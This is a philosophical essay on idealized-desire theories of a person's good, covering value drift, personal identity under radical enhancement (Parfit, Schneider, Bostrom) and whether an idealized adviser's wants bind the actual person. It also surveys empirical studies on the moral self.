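Stuart Armstrong's LessWrong post *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013) describes a series of changes to a person's values that are made without any offer of money. Armstrong wants to be more altruistic, so he imagines a second Armstrong who values other people more. The second makes himself perfectly altruistic toward humans and begins to care more about animals. The third extends equal concern to all sentient creatures, and the fourth, who finds sentience hard to define, extends it to all living things. The fifth can't draw a clear line around life either,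 so he decides to value everything worthwhile, including art. The sixth values everything. The seventh is upset that animals eat each other and damage valuable rocks, so he decides to destroy all life and preserve the remaining objects in stasis.

Armstrong doesn't think the last version's values are any better for having developed from his own, since torture could also get him to accept any values at all. If becoming more altruistic leads to those values, he would rather take a different path.

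The reasoning in this story is poor, and several readers said so. One pointed out that a more intelligent Armstrong would notice that "value all worthwhile things" is circular. Armstrong told another that the exact steps don't matter and invited him to substitute a different example of drift. But among readers who found the result absurd, one thought the reasoning went wrong at the first step and another at the last.

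Yudkowsky joked about showing the story to an AI as an example of what not to do. The AI accepts the example, then asks which step was the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. In another reader's continuation of the joke, the human admits that he isn't smart enough to answer and asks the AI to make him a little smarter. The AI agrees and asks him for a general rule for deciding which upgrades are safe.

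One reader thought that the original Armstrong should have to approve each new version after hearing its case, and that nobody should ever delete him. This would probably have stopped the series early. Another reader pointed out that under this rule a committed racist would never approve a non-racist version of himself, and suggested allowing only two or three steps and letting the resulting version raise the limit later. That would bring back Gandhi's problem, because a changed person would be deciding how much further to go.

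Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays on moral anti-realism, objected to giving the original a veto. He imagined a white man in the eighteenth century who opposes rights for black people because rights for women might come next. The prospect of women's rights shocks the man, but his reaction rests on false beliefs about the world, and he may not realize what his own values imply. Gloor holds that the original should have no vote on the final result before going through all the arguments.

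This is a strong objection to a veto by someone who hasn't heard the reasons. But going through the arguments may change the person. The altruist who has read the whole egoist novel will approve of egoism, so her approval is very weak evidence in its favor. One compromise is to explain each change to the original reasoner without making the change. This works if the resulting mind would be close to the original, and sometimes if it would be moderately different, but the original can't follow the explanation if the resulting mind would be very different.

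Another reader of Armstrong's post proposed simulating an argument between the first and last versions of the reasoner, and accepting the changes only as far as the first version finds them convincing. Someone else asked whether convincing the first version by hypnosis would count. The check therefore needs its own permission rule for which ways of convincing the first version are fair.

Yudkowsky also considered having a "Last Judge", someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, look once at the final result and approve or reject it. The judge would presumably reject the Gandhi who has taken a hundred pills. But the judge couldn't approve the first five pills and reject the other ninety-five, so Gandhi would lose the $5 million he was happy to accept for the first five.

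### Hoping for convergence

Even if none of these sources provides a complete rule, the details may not matter much. Every reasonable procedure might lead a given person to roughly the same wants, whatever the order of the changes and whoever checked them. The man with the workshop is a counterexample, but his case involves an unusually drastic deletion. With milder changes, the results might differ less between procedures.

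Convergence doesn't have to be complete to be useful. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his possible idealized selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could, or to torture cats. If hardly any would, then doing so would be a mistake for him, even if they disagree about much else. He compares this to baldness, since some people are clearly bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs it takes. This is a reasonable reply to the objection that an imprecise rule is useless. However, few people need advice on such clear cases. They are more likely to want it about children, careers or how much to give away, and the idealized selves may well disagree on those questions.

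The meaning of any convergence also depends on what converges. If many different procedures lead one person to the same wants, that is good evidence that the wants don't come from the theorist's choice of procedure, but if one procedure leads many different people to the same wants, the procedure may be responsible. In a comment on his own post, Armstrong imagines a process that leads from ten trillion moral starting points to only a thousand endpoints, and says it would clearly be flawed. A reader replied that any process that searches for good answers will have fewer endpoints than starting points. That is true, but a drug that made everybody love counting pebbles would also have very few endpoints, so their number doesn't show whether people are discovering something or whether the process is overwriting what they cared about.

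### Accepting that the reasoner must choose

Carlsmith's other response is that the reasoner has to make some of these decisions without a standard to follow. Suppose a woman should do whatever she would do with full information. Once she has full information, the theory implies that she should do whatever she would do in her current situation, which is what she is trying to decide. Carlsmith doesn't think this problem affects every version of idealizing subjectivism, since desires may arise without a decision. But he thinks it shows that people can't always find out what to value by looking to another version of themselves.

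In his view, choices like this come up throughout the process, not only at the end. The reasoner partly creates its values by deciding which books to trust, which machines to enter and which enlarged versions of itself to believe. He admits he can't fully explain how such a choice could avoid being arbitrary, but he thinks it differs from picking between two identical bales of hay because the person choosing isn't indifferent. He describes his view as closer to existentialism than to a form of moral realism that assumes less.

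Gloor largely agrees. He doubts that having enough information will make the right answers stand out, though he thinks people may expect it to. They might instead keep facing one hard judgment call after another.

Gloor also criticizes an argument for always deferring to idealized reflection. The argument is that if reasonable procedures converge, a person who sticks to her present convictions misses out, and if they don't converge, no result is better than any other, so she loses nothing by deferring. Gloor replies that this works only for people whose values are still largely unformed. Someone with firm convictions could give up something she thinks is worth fighting for in exchange for the somewhat arbitrary result of one procedure among many. He suggests that she could use a conservative procedure, which works out the questions she is unsure about and protects the convictions she doesn't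 want to risk. For example, she might be certain that she should help others but unsure how much weight to give people who don't exist yet.

This is sensible advice for someone who has already thought hard about her convictions. It also makes the order of changes matter less, because a protected conviction stays the same whatever she learns first. But firm convictions don't always come from careful thought. The man in Gloor's own example is quite sure about who should have rights. The village woman who is proud of having no interest in books could protect that conviction too, and under a conservative procedure she would never go to school.

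## Whether a strongly enhanced reasoner is still the same person

Suppose a theorist follows Gloor's advice and protects a woman's conviction that she should help others, then improves nearly everything else about her mind. The resulting reasoner still wants to help people, but it also wants many things she wouldn't care about, and it feels little personal attachment to its memories of her childhood. Loeb's worry that such wants no longer belong to the original person then becomes a question about personal identity.

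### Three kinds of sameness

People use "the same person" for at least three relations. The first is numerical identity, which a thing has only to itself. Two chairs from one factory are different chairs even if they match in every detail, and a chair is still the same chair after its owner paints it green. The second is psychological continuity, which consists of overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character that link a person at different times. The third is sameness of character or values. Phineas Gage's friends meant that he had lost this when they said he was no longer Gage. They presumably didn't think that he had died and a stranger had taken his place.

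These relations don't always occur together. A woman with severe amnesia may be as gentle as she was before, and a religious convert may remember his old life clearly and despise most of it. Similarity of character also comes in degrees, whereas numerical identity does not.

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone numerically the same person over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) describes a biological view, on which a person is a human animal and survives as long as that animal does. The view's defenders point out that each of us was once a fetus and could end up in a permanent vegetative state, with no mental life to provide continuity. Critics reply by imagining that surgeons move a man's cerebrum into another body, and the patient wakes up with his memories and character. Most people would say that the man had moved too, but the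 biological view implies that he stays behind in the vegetative body.

The biological view gives odd results for idealization whichever way that dispute is resolved. A reasoner who kept its living body would count as the same person however strange its desires became, but a perfect copy of the person's mind on a computer would not. Most of the relevant arguments concern psychological continuity, because a permission rule has to distinguish permitted changes to the mind from forbidden ones.

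### Parfit's overlapping chains

John Locke held that you are the same person as someone in the past if and only if you remember having their experiences. In 1785, Thomas Reid objected with the example of a boy who steals apples, captures an enemy flag as a young officer, and becomes a general in old age. The officer remembers stealing the apples. The general remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the apples. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. Identity can't work like that, because if A is B and B is C, then A must be C.

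Derek Parfit's repair, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), separates connectedness from continuity. Two stages of a life are connected by direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or keeping a belief, a desire or a trait of character. Connectedness is strong if there are enough of these links, which Parfit suggested means at least half the number that hold from one day to the next in nearly every actual life. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. The general may have few direct links to the boy, but he is continuous with him because each day in between is strongly connected to the next.

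The number of links matters because a single link proves little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who receives another person's memory of walking in Antarctica. He now seems to remember the cold and the deep snow, but nobody would say he had become the walker.

Full information faces an unexpected problem. Suppose a reasoner must remember ten thousand possible lives in order to compare them. It may keep every psychological link to the original person, so by Parfit's count it is as strongly connected to her as ever. But her actual life is now one ten-thousandth of what it remembers, and Parfit's count doesn't measure how much of the reasoner's mind those links make up.

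### Why identity may not be what matters

For identity, the psychological view also requires that no one else be continuous with the original in the same way. Parfit used an imaginary operation to argue that this condition is unimportant. Surgeons divide his brain and put one half into the body of each of his two identical brothers. Both patients wake up with his memories, character and plans. He can't be both of them, since they are two people, and nothing favors one over the other. So he is neither, and by the ordinary test he has not survived.

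Parfit thought it would be absurd to fear this operation as he would fear death. If only one half of his brain had survived the transplant, he would have lived on in the patient who received it. A second success can't make the outcome as bad as dying. He concluded that what people have reason to care about is psychological connectedness and continuity, with the right kind of cause. People mistake identity for what matters because it usually accompanies these relations.

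Parfit also thought that some questions about identity are empty. For example, a club might stop meeting, and years later some people might start a club with the same name and rules. Someone who knows all this and still asks whether it is the same club has no further fact to discover. If Parfit is right, the same may be true of someone who asks whether an enhanced reasoner that keeps half of a person's memories and a third of her aims is still that person.

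Parfit's story of the young Russian nobleman, which Tobia used in an experiment, concerns a change in values. The nobleman gives away the estates he will inherit, but he fears that his ideals will fade as he ages. He tells his wife that these ideals are essential to him. If he loses them, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking to revoke the gift is only his corrupted later self.

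When Parfit's nobleman is older, he will probably remember signing the document, and his life will have been continuous since then, but his values will have changed. Parfit thinks people may speak of "successive selves" when psychological connections have become weak, without implying that one human being has literally replaced another. The nobleman's request shows that someone can care more about his ideals than about whether he will still exist in the future.

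However, the nobleman doesn't distinguish a change of ideals from a change of plan. Suppose that at fifty he learns that moneylenders would take the land from the peasants within a year, and he wants to put the land in a trust for them instead. He would be asking his wife for exactly what he once told her to refuse, but for the sake of the same ideals. A theorist who wants to respect the young man's wishes would have to know why the older man changed his mind.

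### Agar and Schneider on radical enhancement

In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), the philosopher Nicholas Agar describes a danger like the nobleman's. He calls a change transformative if it alters people's characteristics in a way that causes and justifies a significant change in how they evaluate many of their own experiences, beliefs and achievements. Radical enhancement, which takes abilities far beyond the present human range, would often be transformative.

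Agar denies that a person's evaluations after enhancement automatically override her earlier ones. For example, a club chess player may count a draw against a grandmaster as the best afternoon of her life. After an enhancement that lets her see every line of play at a glance, the game no longer impresses her. Neither opinion is a mistake, given what she could do when she held it. Agar compares this to *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which people who have been replaced by aliens insist that life is better now, and those not yet replaced have good reason to ignore them.

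Agar's point doesn't depend on whether the chess player survives. She may be numerically the same woman, with a complete memory of that afternoon, and still be a poor judge of what it was worth to her. Over time she may also forget it, since she has little reason to recall her old triumphs if she no longer cares about them.

Susan Schneider (2008), in *Future Minds*, criticizes transhumanism, the movement that favors using technology to radically extend human capacities. She worries that a person might not survive such enhancement. She describes someone who adds an internet connection to their retina, then extra working memory, and becomes a superintelligence after centuries of upgrades. Every object, she says, has essential properties, which it can't lose without ceasing to exist. An espresso machine survives being turned off but not being melted. If an enhancement removes one of a person's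 essential properties, the sharper mind will belong to someone else, and choosing the enhancement would be "tantamount to suicide".

Schneider thinks most transhumanists accept what the inventor Ray Kurzweil calls patternism, a version of the psychological view on which a person is a pattern of information in the brain. Patternism is clear about extreme cases. Tiny robots that repair aging cells would leave the pattern intact, while erasing all of someone's childhood memories would destroy much of it. Schneider finds no clear answer for cases in between, such as deleting a few bad chess habits, erasing the memory of a failed relationship, adding a memory chip for law school, or gaining a bat's echolocation. Becoming superintelligent would probably involve many changes like these.

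She also argues that patternism is false, starting from one of Parfit's cases. A machine scans an astronaut's brain and builds an exact copy on another planet. If the original astronaut stayed alive on Earth, the copy would plainly be someone else. Schneider holds that the life or death of one creature can't settle who another one is. So the copy is someone else even if the scan kills the original, and sharing a pattern is not enough to make two people the same person.

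A defender of the psychological view can reject the middle step, because on that view identity does depend on there being no rival. Parfit's divided-brain case suggests that this strange result is a reason to care less about identity. Idealization also changes the pattern itself, whereas Schneider's copy preserves the whole pattern in new material. Her examples of the law student's chip and the erased relationship are therefore a more serious problem for a theorist who needs the idealized reasoner to be the original person. Nobody has a principled way to say how many such changes a person could survive.

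### Bostrom's reply

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more optimistic. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), he calls a being posthuman if its healthy lifespan, intellect or emotional capacity greatly exceeds what any current human could reach without new technology. He imagines a reader's 170th birthday, with new art forms and music "that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak".

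He grants that a better life for someone may not be a better life for *this* person. Joe Bloggs may agree that the composer Joseph Haydn had the better life, even by Bloggs's own standards. But to become Haydn, Bloggs would have to lose all his memories, goals and skills along with his whole personality, and he might not exist at the end of it. Becoming posthuman is different, Bostrom argues, because a person could keep much of what Bloggs would lose. He thinks the case for survival is strongest under seven conditions:

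- The changes add or improve capacities without sacrificing old ones.
- They happen gradually, over a long period.
- The person freely and competently chooses each step.
- The new capacities don't stop the person from using the old ones from time to time.
- The person keeps their old memories and many of their basic desires and dispositions.
- They keep many of their old relationships.
- The change fits their life story and their idea of themselves.

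A change might meet only some of these conditions and still preserve enough of the person's identity. Bostrom adds that people shouldn't hold technological changes to a stricter standard than migration, a new career or a religious conversion.

Bostrom's main argument compares enhancement with growing up. Every adult has gained enormous abilities since infancy and lost a few, such as the ability to pick up a language without an accent. A standard of identity generous enough to count the infant and the adult as the same person should also cover enhancements that are no more profound. A strict standard might count both changes as breaks in identity, but then such a break need not be bad, since nobody thinks it bad for a child to grow up. Bostrom uses the same comparison against Walter Glannon, who argued that nobody could remain the same person for 200 years because memories and projects don't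 reach that far. Bostrom replies that, by this reasoning, small children should hope not to grow up, since adults remember almost nothing of being two.

The comparison with growing up is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that enhancement must destroy a person. It is less reassuring about any particular enhancement, because it covers only changes of that size or smaller, and a brain the size of a galaxy would go far beyond that. An infant also has few settled values to lose, while a woman of forty has a marriage, a trade, and opinions about how to live, which a change harmless to a baby might wipe out. Bostrom allows for some of this when he says that becoming posthuman may be bad for Mr. Bloggs, even if he would survive it, if he is deeply committed to Mrs. Bloggs and she very much wants him to stay human.

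Idealization also fits Bostrom's conditions less well than an actual life of gradual enhancement does. When a theorist only imagines a person changing, that person doesn't choose any of the steps. A reasoner that thinks alone for a thousand years will keep few of its old friendships. The condition about keeping basic desires can't serve as a rule for which changes are allowed until someone has specified which desires are basic.

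### How far gradual change helps

Gradual change is probably the most popular answer to worries about identity, and Parfit's chains explain its appeal. If a person survives each small step, and survival is transitive, the person survives them all. But few direct links to the original may remain. If a reasoner has an upgrade every year, and each one preserves 90 percent of the remaining direct links, the share left after *n* upgrades is 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>.

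| Upgrades | Direct links to the original that remain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 7 | 48% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.5% |

Each reasoner is strongly connected to the one before, so the fiftieth is psychologically continuous with the original. If strong connectedness requires half the usual links, the reasoner stops being strongly connected to the original at the seventh upgrade. The Gandhi who takes a hundred pills also remains continuous with the original Gandhi after every pill.

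Schneider has a different objection. She imagines a patient whose doctor replaces 1 percent of her neurons at each visit with silicon ones that do exactly the same work. Schneider thinks the all-silicon patient resembles the astronaut's copy and so is not the original, although replacing just 1 percent clearly leaves the original in place. No percentage in between could plausibly mark the end of the person, and she takes this as evidence that patternism is wrong.

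The lack of a sharp line is weaker evidence than she suggests, since baldness has no sharp line either. One could also reverse the argument: if losing 1 percent never makes the difference, the patient survives all hundred visits. But her example shows that small steps alone can't settle whether the patient survives. Several of Bostrom's conditions offer more protection than gradual change alone, because they compare the latest reasoner with the original. A reasoner that must keep its old memories and many of its old desires can't lose 99.5 percent of its links to the original, however slowly it changes.

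### What people say about identity

*The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five experiments with American volunteers on which changes make people say that someone is no longer the same person. In one, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant who has part of his brain replaced after a car crash. Afterwards, depending on the version, he thinks and acts as before, can't recognize objects, or has lost his memories, all his desires, or his moral conscience. Participants rated the statement that the patient is still Jim from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

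The average rating was 2.3 when nothing in Jim's mind had changed and 2.7 when he couldn't recognize objects, a difference small enough to be chance. It was 3.7 when he lost his memories and also when he lost his desires. Losing his conscience had the largest effect, raising the average to 4.8. That is less than one point above the neutral midpoint of 4, so participants as a group were far from certain that Jim was gone.

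In another experiment, 209 people rated how much someone would change after taking a pill that removed a single trait, from 0 percent (the same person as before) to 100 percent (completely different). In a more ordinary scenario, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after forty years and rated how much each of 56 changes altered the friend's true self.

| Kind of trait | Removed by a pill | Changed over forty years |
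|---|---|---|
| Morality | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| Personality | 51.8 | 45.3 |
| Desires and preferences | 40.4 | 31.1 |
| Memory | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Basic cognition, such as attention | not tested | 38.1 |
| Perception | 37.7 | 29.7 |

Losing cherished memories of time with one's parents scored 53.4, while losing memories of commuting to work scored 21.7, lower than nearsightedness. Strohminger and Nichols conclude that memories matter to perceived identity mainly because of their links to other people. In two further experiments, one about souls moving to new bodies and one about reincarnation, participants again expected moral traits to persist more than other traits.

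These results fit poorly with Parfit's count of links, since a few moral traits outweigh a great many memories. They also bear on the four kinds of change that theorists propose. The old friend who had become better at planning ahead scored 39.2, one who knew more words scored 34.3, and one who had become more empathetic scored 57.7. People seem to think that modest gains in knowledge and intelligence leave a person largely intact and that changes in moral feeling go much deeper, but they weren't asked about gains as large as a millionfold increase in memory.

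The most realistic evidence comes from a survey of 248 people, mostly spouses, who knew a patient with a degenerative disease (Strohminger and Nichols, 2015). Seventy-six patients had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behavior; 114 had Alzheimer's disease; and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. Respondents rated how far the patient was "still the same person underneath", from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The average ratings were 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia, 3.37 for Alzheimer's and 4.22 for ALS, although the three diseases disrupted daily life about equally.

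The relatives also rated changes in 15 moral traits, such as honesty and compassion, and 15 others, such as humor and curiosity. In a statistical model covering all three diseases, moral change was by far the best predictor of perceived identity change. After adjusting for the other symptoms, one standard deviation more moral change went with 0.73 standard deviations more identity change. Trouble with language had a small effect (0.15), and Strohminger and Nichols detected no effect of memory loss. The volunteers came from online support groups, and the same relative supplied both ratings, so a wife who felt she had lost her husband might have judged his morals more harshly. However, the relatives saw the patients almost every day, so they knew them well.

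Later work has mostly supported the main finding. Heiphetz et al. (2018) extended it to children aged eight to ten. According to *Investigating the Moral Self*, Jesse Prinz and Shaun Nichols found in 2016 that moral change in either direction disrupts perceived identity more than memory loss does. They also found that the effect shrinks or disappears among people who score high on a measure of psychopathic traits, so it partly reflects what the person judging cares about.

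Memory may matter more when people think about themselves than when they think about others. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) found that people expected to change more from losing their memories or widely shared moral beliefs, such as those about murder, than from changing their preferences or their views on controversial subjects like abortion.

The ratings of the old friend also fit Tobia's finding that the direction of a moral change matters. Becoming cruel scored 70.6 and becoming tenderhearted 58.0, though the two changes may differ in size.

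### What people would agree to

None of this settles whether Jim survives. A majority could be wrong about identity, and participants who say a man is "completely different now" may only mean that he has changed a lot. People say this about a friend who has given up drinking, but they still expect him to repay the money he owes them.

People's judgments about changing their own minds bear more directly on a permission rule that depends on the original reasoner's consent. *Preferences for psychological enhancements* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies that asked young, healthy people about drugs that would improve their own minds. One study let participants say that they wanted to be better at something but would not take a pill for it, which separates reluctance from lack of interest. People were much less willing to improve traits that they considered fundamental to who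 they are. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) ranks 19 traits by how fundamental people thought they were, with reflexes and rote memory at the bottom and empathy and kindness at the top.

People are least willing to take a pill for traits like kindness, which is one of the improvements philosophers most often propose. This is awkward for theorists who want the idealized reasoner to be kinder. The method of change matters too. In the survey *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement*, average support for a compulsory program to increase empathy in all children was 43 points higher when the program used a video game than when it used a pill. Some respondents may have been thinking of side effects, but a theorist who relies on consent can't assume that people will accept any method that produces the right result.

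The reluctance is also easy to shift. Riis and colleagues found that people no longer preferred to change less fundamental traits when an advertising line was about *enabling* their fundamental self instead of enhancing it. A theorist who asked for consent could therefore get a different answer by rewording the question. What people fear losing is still relevant, especially if Parfit is right that some questions about identity have no deeper answer. Two people could then agree on every fact about a proposed change, and one could reasonably refuse it because she cares more about the traits it would alter.

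### Whether the reasoner has to be the same person

An idealizing subjectivist can reply that the idealized reasoner doesn't need to be the original person. Carlsmith sees no clear reason why it should be, and suggests that some form of psychological continuity may be what matters. Railton's idealized reasoner already serves as an adviser, and an adviser can be a different person from the one being advised.

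This reply answers Schneider's charge of suicide, since nobody undergoes the changes. A woman who would never take a pill to become kinder might still be glad to hear what a kinder version of herself would say. The reply also avoids a difficulty that *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* raises for people who hope to become posthuman. Their hope makes sense only if survival matters, which is true only on the ordinary view of identity. But believing that they could become posthuman by uploading their minds or replacing their neurons depends on the revisionary view that a person is just a set of patterns, and Parfit argued that survival doesn't matter on this view. A subjectivist who only consults the idealized reasoner doesn't need to hope for survival.

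Even if the enhanced reasoner is the same person, that isn't enough to give its wants authority over the original's life. Most people would say that Gage was numerically the same man after the accident, but that gives his later wants no authority over his earlier life. The same is true without an injury in the case of the man with the workshop, who is the same person in both versions of his story but wants something in one that is incompatible with what he wants in the other.

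But the reasoner needs some special relation to the original woman, or the theory would make her good depend on the wants of any well-informed stranger. Continuity is too weak, as the fifty upgrades show. Sameness of values would be strong enough, but a subjectivist can't check for it without already knowing the woman's values. Direct connectedness is the best of the three candidates, because a theorist can at least partly measure it and can compare each reasoner with the original. It comes in degrees, so a reasoner with half the woman's memories, projects and attachments might have less authority about her good than one with nearly all of them. A theorist who accepts this gives up the idea of a single ideal reasoner with final authority, and still has to decide how much each connection counts, such as love for her children compared with memories of bus rides.

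## Whether the idealized reasoner's wants bind the original

An idealized reasoner who is the same person as the original may still lack authority over what the original does. Noggle imagines that different courses of events would turn him into a Jesuit monk or a neo-Nazi. He is willing to grant that the neo-Nazi would be numerically the same man. But learning that this man was his future self would disgust him, and it would hardly give him a reason to attend a rally today.

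People sometimes owe something to their later selves. A woman of 25 may save for a pension she has little interest in, because she will need the money at 60. But an idealized version of her is hypothetical and will never need anything, so there must be some other reason for its wants to bind her.

### Railton's adviser

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, changed the question that the theorist puts to the reasoner. His procedure has four steps.

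1. Take an actual person, A, and add unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with complete information about A's body, mind, history and surroundings. Call the result A+.
2. Have A+ consider A's actual situation, including A's tastes and A's ignorance.
3. Ask A+ what it would want A to want if it were to find itself in A's place, not what it wants for itself now.
4. Count as good for A whatever would satisfy the wants that A+ picks out.

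Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler in a foreign country who feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk. He is homesick but also dehydrated, a condition travelers often can't detect in themselves. Milk is hard to digest, so it would unsettle his stomach and worsen the dehydration. Lonnie-Plus, his idealized counterpart, knows this, as well as how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids and what will happen if he goes without them. It would therefore want Lonnie to want clear liquids. Another traveler, Tad, is in the same condition but happens to want clear liquids, so he drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie remains listless. Railton uses the contrast to argue that facts about what is good for people help explain how their lives go, whatever they believe about their own good.

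Lonnie-Plus isn't thirsty, so asking what it wants for itself would not help. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes an uneducated laborer whose idealized counterpart has learned mathematics and loves proving complicated theorems. The counterpart's desire to prove theorems has little to do with what would be good for the laborer. If asked Railton's question, which is what it would want the laborer to want, the counterpart could recommend an afternoon's fishing instead.

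The question also gives the adviser a personal stake in Lonnie's recovery, because Lonnie-Plus has to imagine having Lonnie's stomach trouble himself. A stranger who knew everything might not care whether Lonnie recovered.

Railton admits that A+ may be psychologically unable to set its own present desires aside when it imagines being A. He calls this a measurement problem and compares it to how asking people about their preferences tends to alter those preferences. A physicist can correct for the heat a thermometer adds to a cup of water because she knows what temperature is apart from that thermometer's reading. Idealizing subjectivists can't correct for A+'s desires in this way, because they have no grasp of a person's good that is independent of what A+ wants.

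Railton thinks that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make clear liquids good for him, and that Lonnie-Plus wants them for Lonnie because of those facts. So Railton isn't quite an idealizing subjectivist on this point. He compares the case to radioactive decay. If a sample of uranium has a one-in-five chance of decaying at a certain rate, a perfectly informed physicist will be 20 percent confident that it will, but the physicist's confidence doesn't make the chance one in five. On this account, Lonnie-Plus needs no more authority over Lonnie than a good doctor has. However, many facts are true of Lonnie, and Railton picks out the ones that matter by how Lonnie-Plus would respond to them, so he still has to explain why those responses are the right ones to use.

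### Advice about ends

Lonnie already wants to feel better, so his adviser only has to correct his choice of drink. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, asks about things that are intrinsically good for someone. David, who is also miserable in a foreign country, is about to turn on the radio, which has only boring news. He doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment, and his idealized self would want him to go. If this is because David already loves music, the advice gives him a reason to go, but then his good depends on his present state of mind more than Railton wanted. If David feels nothing for music and would love it only after idealization, Zhuang doesn't see how this gives the actual David a reason to leave the apartment.

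An idealizing subjectivist can accept that David's good depends on his state of mind, but has more trouble saying what the adviser can offer David if he is indifferent to music. Railton has a partial answer, because the relevant facts about Lonnie include his ability to acquire new tastes. If ten minutes in the crowd would win David over, that is already true of him as he reaches for the radio. If he would need ten years of training, a sensible adviser wouldn't send him to the festival tonight. This answer works less well for things David could love only by becoming a very different person.

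### Rosati on authority

Connie Rosati pressed this difficulty in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). She argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, though people need not already want everything that is good for them. In a weaker form that Shemmer quotes, the actual person only has to care that she would want the thing under ideal conditions. According to Norlin, Rosati means how the person would feel under ordinary good conditions, free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

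Norlin illustrates the problem with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To fully grasp how this makes them feel, her adviser needs empathy she lacks. With that empathy, it may want her to stop, but she may not be moved by what it wants. Someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to. If the woman wants to keep her friends, the adviser can point out that she is losing them, but Rosati's objection applies if she doesn't mind losing them.

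Railton expects people to care about their adviser's verdict. Someone who wonders whether a thing is good for them usually suspects that they know too little or haven't thought clearly. Learning that their fully informed self would still want them to want it should ease the worry, and learning the opposite should make it worse. He concedes that this response may be "merely psychological" and not a demand of reason. Noggle quotes the philosopher Mark Johnston, who thinks a person could hear the verdict and reply "So what?" without contempt for reason.

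Norlin calls it an empirical question whether the idealized reasoner's wants bind the original, and the answer probably varies. A man choosing between two treatments will want to know what his fully informed self would choose, but he may care much less if that self also has different feelings about his family.

Rosati also worries that full information would change the adviser's character so much that the original couldn't rule out new traits she would find repugnant. For example, an adviser that has vividly imagined every betrayal in history might have become contemptuous of trust. A woman who values trust would then have good reason to ignore its opinion of her marriage.

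Rosati allows the adviser authority as long as its standpoint addresses the concerns that made the original want a wider view, even if the two aren't the same person in the ordinary sense. So a man who fears that he has never given city life a fair chance has reason to listen to an adviser who knows city life well, even one with a very different temperament. He has less reason to listen if the adviser then tells him to stop loving his brother.

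Sarch (2010) rejects the requirement that something can be good for people in itself only if they are capable of caring about it. He examines five arguments that Rosati gives for it and concludes that none succeeds. Some cases seem to support him, such as a man who is too depressed to care about anything. Most people would say that his daughter's visits are still good for him. But rejecting the requirement doesn't help idealizing subjectivists much. As Noggle points out, part of the appeal of basing people's good on their desires is that it makes their good matter to them. Without that connection, a subjectivist has less reason to consult anyone's wants, idealized or not.

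### Ideals about what kind of person to be

Rosati also objects that full-information theories can't properly handle questions about what kind of person to be, because they identify a person with current motivations that may conflict with the person's ideals. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are already among those motivations. Suppose a timid man admires courage. An adviser that starts from all his motivations considers his admiration as well as his fear, so it can advise him to become braver without appealing to a value he doesn't already hold.

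This is a good answer, although the adviser still has to decide how much the ideal should count against the fear. Beaulieu also argues that full information changes a person's motivations in beneficial ways, so the changes don't take away the adviser's authority. An idealizing subjectivist will find that argument hard to use, because the changed reasoner was supposed to provide the standard of what is beneficial.

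### Noggle's web of the self

Noggle defends only some of the changes. He pictures a person's beliefs and desires as a web. The values, projects and convictions that organize the rest, such as honesty, raising a family or a religious faith, are near the center. Some central desires, such as those for food and love, are probably common to everyone. Passing whims and everyday perceptual beliefs are at the edge and change all the time. Noggle says that a change preserves a person's integrity if it leaves the center intact, and he would idealize only the beliefs and desires outside the center.

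One of Noggle's examples is Dave, an unhappy loner who has never thought of getting a cat and doesn't know what good company cats can be. If Dave knew, he would want one. This new, peripheral desire would serve the wish for companionship that he already has. Noggle therefore thinks the purpose of idealization is to bring a person's less important desires into line with the ones that make her who she is, rather than to detect value more accurately.

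This gives the original much more reason to listen to the adviser, because the adviser's recommendations rest on things the original cares about deeply. It also helps determine how much each psychological connection should count. A woman's love for her children, unlike her memories of bus rides, is close to the center of her web.

Noggle separates the question of how well a life goes for a particular person from the question of what kind of person to be. He compares the first to asking for a good move in chess and the second to asking whether to play chess or checkers. People often answer the second question by appealing to moral ideals or to what they admire, as well as to their own well-being.

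The two questions can overlap. Rosati suggested the case of a man who has memorized Ayn Rand's *The Virtue of Selfishness* and organized his life around her principles. Noggle calls him Randy. Randy's family find him rude and dogmatic, he has trouble keeping friends, and he would very much like to be less isolated. If friendship is also one of his central values, he may have to give up either friendship or Rand's principles. Noggle thinks the rest of Randy's central commitments can guide the choice, though making it will partly change who he is. Noggle also accepts that no sharp line separates the center of the web from its edge.

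The main problem with the proposal is that central commitments can rest on mistakes too. The man who devotes his life to the memory of a fraudulent teacher has built most of his other desires around that devotion. On Noggle's account, this makes the devotion part of who he is, so the theorist shouldn't remove it, even though learning one fact might end it. The theorist would correct the same mistake in a casual admirer of the teacher.

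### An adviser who thinks the original is better off dead

Sobel worries that a vastly superior adviser might think the original better off dead. This is an extreme case of the gap that concerns Rosati. Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out that death may sometimes be best for a person, so the objection applies only if the adviser reaches that verdict by comparing the original's life with the adviser's own.

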